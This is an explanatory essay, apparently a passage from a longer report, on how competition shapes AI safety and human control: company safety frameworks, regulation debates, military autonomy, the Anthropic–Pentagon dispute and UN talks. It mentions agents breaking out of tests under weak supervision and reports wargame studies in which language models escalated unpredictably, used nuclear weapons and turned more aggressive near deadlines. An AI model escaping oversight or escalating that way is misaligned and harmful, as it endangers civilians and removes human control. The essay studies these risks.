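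That policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, normally requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capabilities, and during development if the model reaches "Critical". An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders who feel the pressure to keep up with a rival would therefore decide whether to use the clause, unless the board committee stopped them.

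In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its duties under the EU AI Act, OpenAI says it will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that OpenAI may protect nobody by refusing dangerous help with a cyberattack if anyone can already download a rival's model that gives the same help. The argument is much weaker for oversight of a company's own agents. Another developer's careless supervision doesn't make OpenAI's agents less likely to break out of a test, and a second group of poorly supervised agents adds to the danger.

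The condition about overall risk is also hard to apply. Suppose one company drops a safeguard, and a second decides that dropping it too would add almost nothing to the existing risk. A third could then use the same reasoning. Each step might seem small, but together they would weaken safeguards across the industry.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every competitor did the same. Such a pledge could be useful if companies could check on one another, because each would know that the others would slow down if it did. Without such checks, one company's refusal would release Anthropic from the pledge. Anthropic's delay in November didn't depend on its rivals, although Anthropic alone decides when to end it.

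### Too much regulation or too little?

Some critics think Amodei's proposals would mainly protect companies like his. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down.

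Anthropic could benefit from a law that slowed everyone down, because a company near the front could more easily stay there. Outside audits and embedded evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its budget. But other parts of the plan don't fit this criticism well. The waiting period would fall mostly on companies with the most capable models. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be more likely to ask for a single national standard and a shield against lawsuits.

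Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a company from training a model or using it internally. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because nobody can yet assess these risks precisely. Lifland still prefers giving the government this power to letting companies judge their own risks.

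Other critics think the plans are far too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, supports risk assessments and audits but doubts they would be effective. A company could write a report that met the legal requirements while revealing little. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another for its own use. He also welcomes embedded evaluators but thinks the companies give them less access than promised in order to protect intellectual property.

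In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving toward a cliff in thick fog. He likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when the driver needs to stop. He assumes, optimistically, that the most dangerous stage would take six generations of models. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

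In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded people to leave the frontier developers. If many did, the companies might find it harder to recruit and feel more pressure to change, but they might also have fewer staff willing to stop a dangerous run. Bengio's advice conflicts with Amodei's "race to the top", which depends on responsible people choosing to work at the most responsible company.

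Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first, AI could bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

Part of this disagreement depends on how much time the US can lose before Chinese developers catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower progress in the US would therefore slow them down too. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

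If that is right, the US has room for a 60-day waiting period even without China's agreement. Gould and Bostock estimate the delay at about four months, which is less than the current gap. A lead of six or seven months could not cover the many years that Lifland wants. A slowdown that long would need China to take part, and each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

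## How does military competition change the role of people?

Armed forces have stronger reasons than companies to reduce human involvement. A software company that supervises its agents closely may lose customers to a faster rival, but a ship's crew that takes too long to approve an interception may be killed. However, armed forces also have strong reasons to want weapons that do what their commanders expect.

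### Why armed forces reduce human involvement

Suppose a missile flying at one kilometer a second appears on a ship's radar 30 kilometers away. The crew has at most 30 seconds to stop it. If 20 missiles arrive together and an officer takes five seconds to approve each interception, the officer can approve only six in that time. This is why armies and navies have long had defensive systems that can fire by themselves while a person watches.

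An operator usually controls an attack drone by radio, and an enemy can jam the signal by drowning it out. If the drone needs approval to attack, jamming is enough to stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes two ways around this. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, its operators chose the final targets, and the drones could carry on if they lost the signal. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator.

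Commanders also worry that a rival will decide faster. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new version envisions AI starting actions while people monitor it. That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army also wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. Each side can then cite the other to justify giving AI more control, much as the leader in the race model cuts safety because a follower might overtake it.

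These reasons don't all justify the same amount of autonomy. An incoming missile's speed physically limits how long a crew has to respond, and the crew only has to decide whether to shoot down an object that is about to hit their ship. Planning an attack often takes hours or days, and the planners are partly guessing how fast their rival is. Removing a two-minute human check from a plan that took six hours would save less than 1% of the time.

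### Two standards for human control

The US standard, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop. That phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision.

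Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive allows both, but senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human judgment can come well before the attack, when a commander decides where to send a weapon and what it may hit.

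The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive clarified the review process without adding major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers, which let a weapon skip the review. It also points out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones too.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days, but the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Trump's memo called for faster adoption of AI but also for oversight of autonomous weapons. The directive is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can weaken it without Congress. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human judgment in military AI,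 but neither has passed, as Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent*.

The main alternative is meaningful human control, the standard that a person must understand and be able to determine each use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. It later explained that the technology should be predictable, the user should have accurate information about the weapon and the place of attack, and someone should have time to intervene and should be accountable for the result. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) treats meaningful human control as one safeguard alongside limits on a weapon's design and oversight throughout its life.

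Both standards are vague. US diplomats said in 2016 that theirs was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. No treaty defines meaningful human control, so the right-hand column of this table is an interpretation.

| Weapon | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense battery that can fire by itself while a crew watches | Allowed, with no senior review if it defends an occupied base, ship or vehicle against a very fast or very large attack | Probably allowed if it fires only at missiles in a limited area, and the crew understands its weaknesses and can stop it |
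| Drone that selects its own target | Allowed after senior review or a waiver | Not allowed if it searches a wide area for anything that fits a description; perhaps allowed against radars in a small area for a short time |
| Software that proposes targets | Allowed, and mostly outside the review because a person selects the target | Allowed only if that person has enough time and information to reject a proposal |

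Drones are the hardest case. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. Under the US directive, the answer could determine whether the weapon needed a senior review. Under meaningful human control, it would matter more whether the commander could still predict what the drones would hit, which might include a civilian truck parked among the trees.

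### How supervision failed in the Patriot incidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three people, even though crews were supervising both batteries.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 23. The Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The inquiry found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

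Ten days later, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported an incoming missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. But the battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, it fired.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop, but it had little evidence apart from the software's mistaken classification, which automation bias would have made harder to doubt. In the second incident, people were on the loop and apparently thought they still had a decision to make. A clearer display of the battery's mode might have prevented the second incident but not the first. Directive 3000.09 now requires weapons to give operators clear feedback on their status.

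In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that it operated largely automatically, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Software that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its alarms.

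The Patriots also engaged all nine missiles and probably destroyed every one, so a long human check before each shot could have led to deaths too. Better identification signals and links to other radars would have helped more, because they would have given the crews an independent reason to hold fire.

### Twenty seconds to review a target

A crew facing a missile has little time because of physics. When software proposes targets, commanders often choose how much time reviewers get.

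In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

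At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

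Outsiders can't check the officers' figures, and a few officers may not have seen how every unit worked. But several people with direct experience gave similar accounts, and the military's reply was mostly about what the software was and what the rules required, which doesn't show how long people spent on each name. Both sides agree that a person was involved, so a rule that requires only human involvement would allow the 20-second check as well as a careful investigation.

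The US plans to use AI more widely in targeting. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster. Its chief AI officer said the network would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". The Pentagon told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. These assurances would be easier to assess if the Pentagon published how long its reviewers take and how often they reject a proposal.

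### Language models in wargames

Military agents may also propose whole plans. Scale AI, a company that works with the US military, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Researchers have used wargames to study what language models might recommend in a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries. They tested five models, using the same model for every country in a game. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiations to nuclear attacks. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came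 mostly from a model that hadn't been through the usual safety training.

That study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have been more restrained. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models' choices were fairly similar to the experts' overall but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' simulated discussions were also unrealistically harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models chose, which suggests that a model might not follow a commander's guidance about restraint.

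In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no set end but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

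The game, models and available actions in Payne's experiment differed from those in the 2024 study, so it isn't a strict replication. The much higher rate of nuclear use may come from the game, which was about nuclear crises, rather than the models. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and its models are now several generations old. The effect of the deadline is the most relevant result for military competition. A model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may recommend something different as a deadline approaches, when a human reviewer would have little time to notice.

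### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's argument with the Pentagon centered on reliability. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

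Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Amodei accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't restrict the military more than the law does. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. A senior official said Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation.

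The Pentagon is right that calling a supplier for permission during a battle would be unworkable. But a model can be unreliable even when its use is lawful. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" could include them, and the company that trained the model may know more than the Pentagon about when the model fails.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree. When it refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Courts have since reached opposite results on the two designations.

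On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and that the first law concerned sabotage by an adversary. It also found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers any supplier that might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented,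 warning that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing restrictions the government disliked.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until a court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

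Neither court decided whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but the dispute shows how commercial competition can weaken one company's limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. If one company refuses, the military may therefore get a model from another supplier and use it in the same way.

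### The United Nations talks

A treaty could apply the same limits to every supplier and army in the countries that joined. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

At the treaty's previous review conference, in December 2021, Russia, the US and others opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons, and the countries sent the issue back to a group of experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that they agreed only to recognize principles from 2019, including that people must remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, since an army can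 hold a commander responsible for a strike the commander couldn't have predicted.

At the next review conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, countries agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not agree that it would be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will make recommendations on both its legal status and its content.

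*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News, 2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest.

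The agreement is a real change from 2021 because the countries now have a date and a mandate to develop an instrument. But any of the 128 members can still block the result in 2028, and the militaries developing these weapons have two more years to become dependent on them.

Some observers and former officers want countries to prepare for talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Such talks would have plenty of support, since 163 countries backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Supporters of the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines took this route, and the ban greatly reduced the use of mines even though the US, Russia and China never joined. The route might work less well for autonomous weapons. A country may give up mines without expecting its rivals to do the same, but it will find it harder to give up autonomous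 weapons if it believes its rivals' weapons can react faster than its own soldiers.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

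VOA reports that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. Chinese state media gave a more general account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that they reported Xi telling Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included it in its written summary of the meeting.

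Without a text of the 2026 agreement, nobody can tell how much it covers. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone that chose one truck to destroy would violate a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major actions. "Involved" could mean approving each target or only launching the operation. If launching is enough, the V2U might comply as long as a person has to decide to send it.

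Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, but also that the US had to stay ahead in AI. On September 30, Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones. These positions are compatible only if the agreement allows a lot of autonomy. It could still be a useful start, because two rivals that have accepted the principle can negotiate what it means. Liao would begin by identifying specific ways AI errors could start or escalate a war.

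### Why outsiders can't easily verify human control

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Even a detailed treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person will approve its attacks.

The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can recognize and track targets by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. In 2023, however, its chief executive said the operator still had to make the final decision to attack. The same drone could therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on its software settings and the orders its operators receive. A country could change those settings soon after passing an inspection.

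The wreckage of an attack often doesn't show whether a person controlled the weapon. In 2021, a UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones. Some analysts believe the drones attacked without a link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that they were fully autonomous.

Even the company that trained a model may be unable to check whether a military customer is keeping its promises about how it uses the model. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's requests to Claude. China has even less chance of finding out whether the Pentagon is keeping a promise.

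In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon keep evidence of every attack by recording the operator's commands and its own sensor data. The country using the weapon would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code calculated from it. If someone later questioned the attack, the country could hand over the record, and the body could use the code to check whether the record had been changed.

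This could deter a country from inventing an approval after a disputed strike. It would not reveal weapons the country had hidden from inspectors, or prove that the person who approved an attack understood it, since even a 20-second check could leave a perfect record. A treaty might be easier to enforce if it limited things outsiders can sometimes observe, such as whether a weapon attacks people, how large an area it searches and how long it stays in the air.

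### What commanders want

An unpredictable weapon endangers the army that uses it, and the claim that competition forces armies toward full autonomy leaves this out. The Patriot incidents killed allied aircrews. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but AP quotes him as saying that people need to be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

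The history of autonomous weapons suggests that the need for speed doesn't always lead militaries to remove people from decisions. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, yet three decades later many armies still keep a person in the decision even when their weapons could operate without one. Just Security found no reports that the US has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon hasn't directly denied doing so.

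But commanders want predictability, not human approval itself, so a drone that reliably destroyed only radars might satisfy them with nobody watching. Their caution may also weaken during a war, such as the one the reports of the V2U came from. An army losing most of its drones to jamming may accept a less predictable weapon, because a drone that sometimes picks the wrong target is more useful to it than one that never arrives.

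Commanders also don't suffer all the harm from a mistake. They have good reason to prevent attacks on their own troops, but less reason to prevent the death of a misidentified civilian in another country. No single commander has much control over whether two armies' fast-moving systems escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. Competition is most likely to reduce human involvement where mistakes would kill foreign civilians, because the attacking army loses least from those mistakes.
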